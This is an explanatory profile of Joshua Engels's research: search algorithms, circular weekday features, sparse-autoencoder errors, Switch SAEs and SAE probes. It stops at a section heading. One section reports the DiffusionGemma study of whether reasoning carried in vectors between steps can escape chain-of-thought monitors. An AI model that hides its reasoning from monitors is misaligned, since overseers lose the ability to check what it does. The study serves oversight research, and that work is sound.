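# Joshua Engels on multi-dimensional features, the limits of sparse autoencoders and the scaling of AI oversight

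## Engels's career and the ideas behind the research

Joshua Engels is a research scientist on the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind. Most of his papers since 2024 are on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained neural network computes. With co-authors, he found circular representations of days and months in language models, examined what sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, leave out, and estimated how often weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. Before working on these subjects, he designed fast search algorithms.

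### Vector search

Software can turn an image, a document or a product into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar items lie close together. Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored vector closest to a query. Comparing the query with every vector in a large collection takes too long, so practical systems accept one that is only slightly farther away than the closest.

Engels, Landrum and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with Window Filters*, added a condition to the search. Each item also has a number, such as a date or a price, which must fall within a range the user picks. A user might want hiking photos only from last summer, for example. One existing approach discards everything outside the range and checks the remaining items one by one, which is slow for wide ranges. Another searches the whole collection and then discards results outside the range,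 which is slow for narrow ones. The researchers instead sorted the items by this number and built a search index for the whole collection, each half, each quarter and so on, so that a few of these blocks could cover any range. Their best method ran up to 75 times faster than the best existing one at the same accuracy, with the largest gains on medium-width ranges. The older methods were still slightly faster on ranges covering at least half the collection.

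This line of work includes three other main papers. *Practical Near Neighbor Search via Group Testing* (Engels, Coleman and Shrivastava, 2021) tests whole groups of vectors at once to avoid computing distances. *DESSERT* (Engels, Coleman and colleagues, 2022) searches over sets of vectors, such as a document with one vector per word. *PECANN* (Yu, Engels and colleagues, 2023) uses approximate search to sort large datasets into clusters.

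Engels wrote the 2021 paper at Rice University, the 2022 paper at the company ThirdAI and the later two at MIT. There he joined physicist Max Tegmark's group and, according to MATS's profile *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, was a PhD student working on mechanistic interpretability. Engels (2025) gathered much of that work into *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, which MIT's records list as a May 2025 master's thesis advised by Tegmark.

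### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network holds one vector for each token, called the activation. In the models Engels has studied most, each activation has a few thousand entries. Interpretability researchers want to know what those numbers stand for, whereas a search algorithm only has to compare vectors.

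Researchers usually explain a language model in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents in its activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input in some subset, and they call the feature active on that subset. Their simplest example maps a token such as "7" to the value 7. This feature is one-dimensional and active only on whole numbers.

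Most neurons, which are the individual entries of an activation, do not correspond to a single feature and tend to respond in several unrelated contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives superposition as one hypothesised cause. Under superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles, and a model can use one of those for each feature. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others, but this interference stays small as long as only a few features are active at a time.

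Written out, the activation x is a sum

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

in which each v is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature on the current input. The sum has many more terms than x has dimensions, but on any given input nearly all the strengths are zero.

The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims about this formula. The first is that every feature lies along a single direction, so each f is a single number. The second is that the activation is a sparse sum of such features. Roughly speaking, Engels and his co-authors accept the sparse sum but reject the claim that every feature has a single direction. A circle of weekdays needs a plane, so its f has to be a pair of numbers and its v a pair of directions. They point out that such a feature is still "linear" in one sense, since a plane is a linear subspace, even though it isn't a line. The word "linear"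 has caused a fair amount of confusion in the field.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

If activations are sparse sums, an algorithm might recover the directions from the activations alone. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer model.

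An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list h, and the decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂ of the original. In the form that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use, with shorter symbols:

Encoder: h = σ(E(x − b) + c)

Decoder: x̂ = Dh + b

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + S(h)

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors, and training adjusts all four to make the loss small. Each entry of h is a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D form the dictionary. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the average number of nonzero latents is its L0.

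The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. Sparsity comes from σ and S, whose roles vary between designs. A TopK SAE sets all but the k largest entries of h to zero and needs no further penalty, so S is zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets each entry below its latent's learned threshold to zero, and S adds a fixed penalty for each entry that remains nonzero.

In a toy example, the activations have three dimensions and a TopK SAE has four latents, of which it keeps two. Both b and c are zero, and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the activation x = (3, 2, 0.1).

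| Latent | Direction | Score | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.88 | 0 |

The decoder adds three times the first direction to twice the second and gets (3, 2, 0). This leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.1), with a squared length of 0.01. Engels, Smith and Tegmark call such remainders dark matter. Latent 4 scores 1.88 almost entirely because its direction overlaps with that of latent 1. Superposition causes this interference, and the limit of two active latents removes it.

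A sparse autoencoder is trained to find a dictionary that rebuilds a model's activations accurately from few pieces, but the loss doesn't measure whether those pieces are the concepts the model itself uses.

With probes, researchers instead start with a property they have already chosen and look for it in the same vectors. To test whether a model represents that a passage is in French, they collect activations from French and non-French text and fit a weight to each entry so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the sum also separates passages not used in the fitting, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. Engels and colleagues mention work by Hanna and others, who found the numbers from 0 to 100 laid out in a U shape inside a language model, but also found that the shape had no causal role. To show that a model uses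 a representation, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples and can find features that nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues combined the two methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) to test whether SAE latents make better probes. Engels worked on the paper as a fellow of MATS, a twelve-week programme, with an optional extension, that places new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, was a co-author. He writes in *About Me* that he does most of his mentoring through a MATS stream.

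### Google DeepMind and the DiffusionGemma study

Engels now works at Google DeepMind, and with Nanda he has supervised later MATS fellows. Some of the work there is practical, such as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which appears on his colleague Arthur Conmy's publication list with Engels as second author. MATS lists his current subjects as post-training science and alignment stress testing. Post-training is everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text, chiefly fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. On his mentor page, *Joshua Engels*, he says he wants to understand how this stage "causes alignment-relevant behavior" and proposes, among other projects, testing whether training can make a model's written reasoning misleading to a reader.

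Written reasoning is also the background to the study he led in June 2026. Most leading AI systems work through a problem in text, one token at a time, before they answer. A person or a second model can check this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from its Gemma 4 model, produces text differently. It fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises them all together, usually in 12 to 16 steps and at most 48. Between steps it passes along the current tokens and one dense vector per position. This vector blends the embeddings (the vectors a model stores for tokens) of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. The model can therefore carry several candidates for a word from one step to the next without this being visible in the text.

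In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) first measured how much reasoning could go unseen. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computations, each depending on the one before, that never passes through a point a person can read. For the corresponding Gemma 4 model, their upper bound is 21,235. If the vectors between DiffusionGemma's steps are unreadable, 48 steps form a single chain of 608,016, 28.6 times as long. If they are readable, the chain breaks at every step and the figure falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The 608,016 figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after about a third of the steps.

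So it matters a great deal whether anyone can read the vectors. The authors rebuilt each one from its eight most probable tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on benchmarks of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% didn't reduce its performance either.

This shows that a few tokens carry all the information the model needs on those tests, but not yet that the tokens make sense to a reader. To check, Engels and colleagues ran 800 user prompts and compared the intermediate tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as interpretable if it matched the final token at its own position or within ten places of it, or if it was among the 50 nearest neighbours of such a token. Engels had worked on nearest neighbours before. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of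 tokens passed even at the first step. With the top eight, many failed, especially towards the end, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are close to noise. Engels and colleagues still take these failures seriously, because they cannot rule out that such tokens carry hidden reasoning. The 1.1 figure is therefore better supported under the probability cut-off than under the top-eight rule, although performance held up equally well under both.

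Monitors that read only the finished text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. However, most of those responses ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma writes one canvas after another in order, like other models. Its behaviour within a single canvas was stranger. When asked to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3, it sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the calculation depended on a digit that doesn't appear in the answer.

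The authors are wary of assuming that other models' vectors will be as readable. DiffusionGemma's vectors between steps are readable largely because its design pushes them towards the embeddings of real tokens. A model with a different design or a much longer canvas might lack this tendency, and heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only final results could gradually remove it. They want developers to repeat the measurements on each new model that reasons in vectors.

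## Circular features for days and months

To claim that the circle of weekdays is a single feature, Engels and colleagues needed a definition that would include it but exclude pairs of unrelated one-dimensional features, which also span a plane. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two smaller parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together, and irreducible otherwise.

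Latitude and longitude are the authors' example of a reducible feature. Every place has both, but the authors treat them as independent because knowing how far north a city is doesn't tell you how far east it is. A model that stores both would have two one-dimensional features. The other kind of reducible feature might combine a direction for French text with a direction for computer code. An activation would lie along one or the other and almost never in between.

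A circle cannot be split in either way. Its coordinates depend on each other. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 1, its second must be 0, and if its first is 0, its second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence, because the result is the same circle. A straight line crosses the circle at two points at most, so no one-dimensional part accounts for much of it.

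Real activations are noisy, so the authors replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores for a feature f, where a and b are the parts that a rotation produces:

Separability index: S(f) = min I(a; b), over all rotations

Mixture index: M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]), over all v and c

I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one part from knowing the other. In two dimensions, the authors estimate it at 1,000 angles and keep the lowest value. A result near zero means that the parts are almost independent at some angle. For the mixture index, they look for the thin band that contains the largest share of the points. The vector v and the number c set the band's direction and position, and ε sets its width relative to the spread of the points. A large share means that many inputs lie close to a single line. An irreducible feature should have a high S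 and a low M. The authors acknowledge that both scores describe only how the points are distributed, not what the model does with them.

### The search for circles

Each SAE latent contributes one direction, so an SAE needs several latents to rebuild a circle. Engels and colleagues guessed that the dictionary vectors of such latents would point in similar directions. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they grouped the vectors into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For each cluster, they took the tokens that activated any of its latents, rebuilt the activations from those latents alone, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. Leaving out the other latents removes the other information in the activations.

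Three of the plots showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in a circle. The circles usually appear in the second and third components. The first component is a kind of intensity that sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and his coauthors had picked out these three clusters by eye before scoring them. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the product of S and 1 − M, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, although a second way of combining them put days 8th, years 12th and months 105th.

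Few other clusters showed a clear pattern. A co-author gave details in a comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), a post by Jake Mendel of the safety organisation Apollo Research. The team had also looked through about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, a larger open model, and only the days and months seemed clearly interesting. They had tried grouping latents by how often they fire together, instead of by direction, and found nothing of interest. It's hard to know what to conclude from this. Multi-dimensional features may be rare, or most of them may have more than two dimensions, in which case a person looking at flat plots would probably miss them.

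Later work suggests that the method was at least part of the problem. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, gave each latent a quadratic function of the activation instead of a single direction. A single latent can therefore respond to a whole curved region, without a later clustering step. They found multi-dimensional shapes to be "highly prevalent" in language models, and latents built from several directions lowered the reconstruction error. However, they point out that earlier autoencoders tend to return the geometry built into them, and the same worry applies to autoencoders designed to find curved regions.

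### Moving Monday to Thursday

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Pairing each starting day with each offset from one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and the months give 144.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
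|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circular features but does no better than guessing on these sums, so the experiments used only the other two models. Oddly, both of those models fail almost completely when the same sums are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

For each layer, Engels and his coauthors took the activations at the day's token and kept their coordinates along the five directions of greatest variation. They then fitted a circular probe, a linear map from those five coordinates to a point on a circle. Neighbouring days are about 51.4° (360°/7) apart. If Monday is at 0°, or (1, 0), then Wednesday is at 102.9°, or (−0.22, 0.97).

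Suppose the researchers want the model to treat Monday as Thursday without changing the prompt. They shift the activation within the plane so that the probe reads 154.3°, Thursday's angle. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, because the model may hold a second copy of "Monday" there that would interfere. If the model takes the starting day from the circle, its answer should move to 257.1°, which is Saturday. Two days after Saturday is 360°, or Monday again, so a model that added angles would need no extra step at the end of the week.

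Engels and his co-authors did this for every prompt and every alternative day or month. They measured the logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and subtracted the new answer's logit from the original answer's. A negative difference means the new answer is ahead. In the early layers, changing the two dimensions of the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the token's entire activation with one from the other prompt, and it usually worked better than replacing all five directions. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

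A probe fitted to a circle will tend to find one, so Engels and his coauthors also tested the plane that their clustering of SAE features had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. On that layer the SAE plane did slightly worse than the ordinary circular probe, with an average logit difference of −2.01 against −2.58, but it transferred far better to layer 6. There it gave −2.32, while the circular probe from layer 8 gave 0.029 and so failed to put the new answer ahead on average.

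### Adding in tens

Engels and his coauthors wrote "Yes, the circle is causal!" on a conference slide, and their patching experiments support that. Their paper makes the stronger claim that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. The experiments are weaker evidence for this claim because they change the starting day and measure the final answer. A model could get the day from the circle and then compute the sum in some other way.

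Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the two models, does this. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

The researchers first repeated the circular-probe experiment. The circle for the starting day or month was present at its own token across many layers. But the model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, and no reliable circle for the answer appears there until layers 22 to 25. They then moved the part of the activation that carries the sum from one kind of prompt to another. Moving it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Moving it from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Such transfers gave the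 predicted sum, with or without the extra hundred, more than 60% of the time. They also preserved the difference between 9 and 21, which both mean September and would be the same point on a calendar circle.

Llama's mistakes fit this account. Most were on questions that run past the end of the cycle, such as which month is two months after December, whereas a rotation would work the same way from every starting month. This is the weakest clue, because Llama 3 8B made only one error on the 144 prompts about months in the earlier study.

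The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons fall into groups that each work out the sum within a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes its result to a plane in which numbers lie on a circle. So the model computes with circles of numbers rather than circles of days or months. This weakens the original account of weekdays and months but supports the broader idea that models use multi-dimensional features.

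Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays fit only if Monday is numbered 5 in one experiment and Saturday 0 in another, and they don't claim to understand how the model numbers them. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral 7B may well work differently.

### What "linear" should mean

The paper first appeared in May 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After critics objected that a circle still lies in a linear subspace, the authors agreed and changed "Linear" in the title to "One-Dimensionally Linear".

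Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, set out the distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He admitted that his team had caused some of the confusion, because its earlier definition combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Linearity requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity. A circular feature can meet both requirements. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the centre, and moving outwards along the ray for "Tuesday" makes "Tuesday" stronger without turning it into another day. Olah considers linearity a much deeper claim than one-dimensionality. Researchers can adapt most interpretability work to multi-dimensional features with little change, but if features don't add and scale, they have to start again on basic questions such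 as how to think about a model's weights.

On this view the circles are a modest correction. Mendel thought they pointed to a bigger gap, which concerned the order of the days rather than the number of dimensions. Superposition doesn't explain why Tuesday sits between Monday and Wednesday. Someone who knew every feature and when it was active, but placed the directions at random, would build a space with the same features but less of the information that the model can use. As one reply to the post pointed out, a full list of correlations between the features would determine their arrangement, but such a list restates the geometry without explaining it.

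Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, presented a feature that breaks the rules of adding and scaling, which neither Olah nor Mendel offered. In their view, the circles challenged only the claim that features are one-dimensional, not the claim that they are directions. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence into one running vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks stored the symbols at different magnitudes, one inside another like the layers of an onion. Scaling a symbol up or down therefore changes its position in the sequence rather than its intensity.

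To test this, they tried to replace one stored symbol with another. In networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, swaps that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked, while swaps that assumed the onion worked 83% and 87% of the time. With 512 dimensions or more, the linear swaps worked at least 91% of the time. The onion is a counterexample to the claim that networks learn only linear representations, but it comes from tiny networks with little room to store information, and language models have far more.

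Engels and colleagues now describe their result as a refinement of the one-dimensional hypothesis. They leave it to later work to determine whether models use any representation in a way that requires it to be non-linear.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Olah also asked what distinguishes one multi-dimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that happen to lie near each other. He suggested continuity as a test. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for a single feature.

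In a very similar earlier experiment with Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues plotted the activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early versions moved towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle could represent time continuously.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) seemed to provide further support in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, then moved the activation along it. The model's preferred answer moved steadily from each day to the next. When they moved the activation in a straight line between two days, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

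In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested both results and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Their main experiments also used Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days and measured how far each time shifted the day's angle. The shifts went in the direction the earlier paper had reported, but none exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size. Nearly all the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

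They then checked whether the model uses the small part that remains. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equal push outside the plane, along the direction from early to late, made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the opposite push made it 1.8 hours earlier. This is stronger evidence than the angles alone, because it shows that the model represents the time of day, but not in the circle.

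When the text left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of across the gap to the next. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the points for each day looked widely scattered at first. Most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that common shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

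Gupta and colleagues found that the smoothness of steering depends on the layer. At layer 28, near the output, a gradual change in the activation leads fairly directly to a gradual change in the answer. When they moved the activation at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They interpret the regions where the output barely changes as places where activations naturally occur. This interpretation is less secure, because some of the pattern comes from the tokens for the weekday names themselves, and they say that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity marks natural activations.

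The continuity claim therefore looks wrong for weekdays, at least the version in which the circle also stores the time of day. Engels and colleagues did not make continuity part of their definition, but they expected it to lower the mixture index. Without it, a line can always pass through two of the seven isolated points, so the index can't fall below two-sevenths, or 29%. The weekdays are still hard to split, though less so than a full circle would be. By Olah's test, they look more like seven related one-dimensional features.

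The order of the days still holds, and so do the patching results, because those experiments moved the activation from one day's position to another's. Engels and his co-authors had also swept Mistral's activation through points between the days, but they recorded only the highest-scoring answer, which would give seven wedges whether or not the representation was continuous. Gupta and colleagues, who thank Engels and his co-author Eric Michaud for comments on their draft, don't regard the circle as spurious. They also note that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven, and they leave continuously varying concepts such as colour for later work.

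## What sparse autoencoders miss, and whether they beat simpler tools

The search for circles used only the part of each activation that an SAE had rebuilt. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues studied the part it leaves out. Wider SAEs leave out less, but earlier work had found that this error levels off above zero as the width grows. If so, SAEs may fail to capture some of what a model stores, however many latents they have.

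### Predicting the error

Engels and his coauthors tested how well linear regressions on the original activation x could predict an SAE's error, using SAEs trained on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fit the regressions on 150,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. Regressions that predicted the squared length of the error explained 70% to 95% of its variance, depending on the SAE. Regressions that predicted the error vector itself explained 15% to 72%.

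The toy SAE described earlier shows how this can happen. For the activation (3, 2, 0.1), it kept latents 1 and 2, and the error was (0, 0, 0.1). Whenever it keeps those two, the error is the third coordinate of x, so a matrix that copies this coordinate predicts the error exactly. But for (0.1, 2, 3), latents 3 and 4 score highest, and the error is about (−1.4, 2, −2), far from the (0, 0, 3) that the same matrix would predict.

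Engels and colleagues split the error of real SAEs along these lines:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

B is the matrix that best predicts the error from x. Bx is the linear error, and the remainder r is the nonlinear error. A large linear error suggests that the SAE leaves out much the same directions every time. The reconstructions are also about 10% too short, which makes part of the error a scaled-down copy of x, but this doesn't fully explain the linear error. If it did, the cosine similarity between Bx and x would be near 1, and it was measured at about 0.5.

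The linear part of the error shrinks as SAEs get wider. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stays roughly constant with width at a fixed L0. In other layers it falls somewhat, though there are too few SAEs for those layers to be sure. If the middle-layer pattern continues, wider SAEs will never remove the nonlinear error in those layers.

The linear and nonlinear errors also seem to contain different things. Engels and his coauthors took an SAE whose two errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The differences were small: the SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Each error damaged the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error isn't just harmless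 noise.

One possible cause is the encoder, which might pick the wrong latents from a good dictionary. To test this, the researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that picks latents one at a time based on the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. With the same number of active latents, this cut the total error by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. The remaining possible causes are the dictionary itself and the assumption that activations are sparse sums.

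### Circles and dense features

Eric Michaud, a co-author of the paper on circular features, later asked whether such features could make SAEs scale badly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models an SAE as having a fixed number of latents to divide among features. A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent, but a circle can take many more, because each extra latent lets the SAE divide the circle into shorter arcs and reduce the loss a little. Training might therefore use many latents on a common circle and leave fewer for rarer features.

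Whether curved features take up a growing share of an SAE's latents depends on two rates. Suppose the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the curved features do take up a growing share, and the fraction of latents that discover new features tends to zero. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

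The authors don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their best evidence suggests they don't. SAEs trained on hollow spheres kept improving as latents were added. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they do on the weekday circle, the gains stopped at about two latents per dimension. The theory also accounts for only some of the dark matter. According to Engels and colleagues, features that an SAE hasn't yet learned appear mainly in the linear error, so missing rare features wouldn't explain the nonlinear part.

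Another possibility is that some features aren't sparse. Many SAEs have latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these "dense" latents were accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE did learn dense latents, so these come from the model's activations.

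Most dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent both directions along a line. Some pairs track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which a model needs all the time. Others affect how confident the model is in its next word, or make words with a particular first letter more likely. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. They didn't measure how much dense features add to SAE error, but their result makes it more plausible that sparsity is the wrong assumption for part of the activation.

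### Switch SAEs

Making an SAE wider can fix some of its errors, but it takes a lot of compute. In an ordinary SAE with 24,576 latents, the encoder has to score every latent for each activation, even if the SAE then keeps only 32, because the scores determine which ones to keep. The decoder can skip the unused latents, so it doesn't add to this work in the same way.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, borrowed a technique from large language models that use only some of their parameters on each input. They divided the SAE into smaller SAEs, called experts, and added a router, a small linear layer that gives each expert a probability. Only the most probable expert processes the activation, so with 16 experts of 1,536 latents each, the encoder scores 1,536 latents instead of 24,576. Multiplying the output by the chosen expert's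 probability lets training adjust the router, and an extra loss term pushes the router to use all the experts about equally.

On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute. When Mudide and colleagues gave each expert as many latents as an entire TopK SAE, so that both used about the same compute per activation, the Switch SAEs had lower error at the same sparsity.

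At equal total width, Switch SAEs did worse than TopK SAEs. Features don't divide neatly into groups that never occur together, so several experts may each need their own copy of a common feature. Between 5 and 10% of the Switch SAEs' latents had a near-duplicate, while TopK SAEs had practically none. The disadvantage shrank as the SAEs grew, which is encouraging because very wide SAEs most need the compute savings. But the method did noticeably worse on the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks, the two kinds of component inside each layer. The experiments also didn't test whether duplicates interfere with using the latents to steer or explain a model.

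### Probing with SAE latents

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task, training probes. They gathered 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Their main experiments used the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

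To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them. For comparison, they trained five standard kinds of classifier directly on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain any extra information, but the hope was that using only a few meaningful latents would make a probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

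This should matter most when the data are poor, so the authors created four difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** "yes" examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels were flipped at random.
- **Covariate shift:** the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language.

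They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

With five baselines and many SAE probes, it's easy to find an SAE probe that happens to win on the test data. Engels and his coauthors avoided this with a "quiver of arrows" method. They picked the baseline with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. The difference in test AUC is what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available when choosing a probe without seeing the test answers.

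With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Average performance didn't improve with scarce data or imbalanced classes either, although the procedure sometimes selected SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets. Validation data predict test performance poorly under label noise and covariate shift, so for those conditions Engels and his coauthors compared a single SAE probe with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE probe didn't help with noisy labels and often did worse on shifted prompts.

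One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 when the authors translated the test prompts into French. They also had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. It mostly detected the English words, although its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", suggested that it detected the concept.

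Removing irrelevant latents helped only slightly. Another language model ranked the probe's eight latents by relevance, and keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUC on the translated prompts by just 0.024. So the main problem was the latent itself. This may not be a problem with SAEs in general, though, because the SAEs for Gemma were trained mainly on English text.

An Anthropic team had earlier found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. That team used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, rather than its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random subset of their datasets:

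| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooled, chosen on validation data | Last token or pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The pooled baseline in the last row learns how much weight to give each token. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from comparing an SAE probe that used the whole prompt with a baseline that used only the end of it.

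SAEs looked most useful for finding faults in datasets. One latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Another latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as correct. The authors could also find both problems with a logistic regression probe, by looking at which text it responded to most. Still, the grammar latent was better than the probe at classifying the mislabelled sentences, and public tools for browsing latents make this kind of check easier with SAEs.

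### From "absolutely something" to deprioritisation

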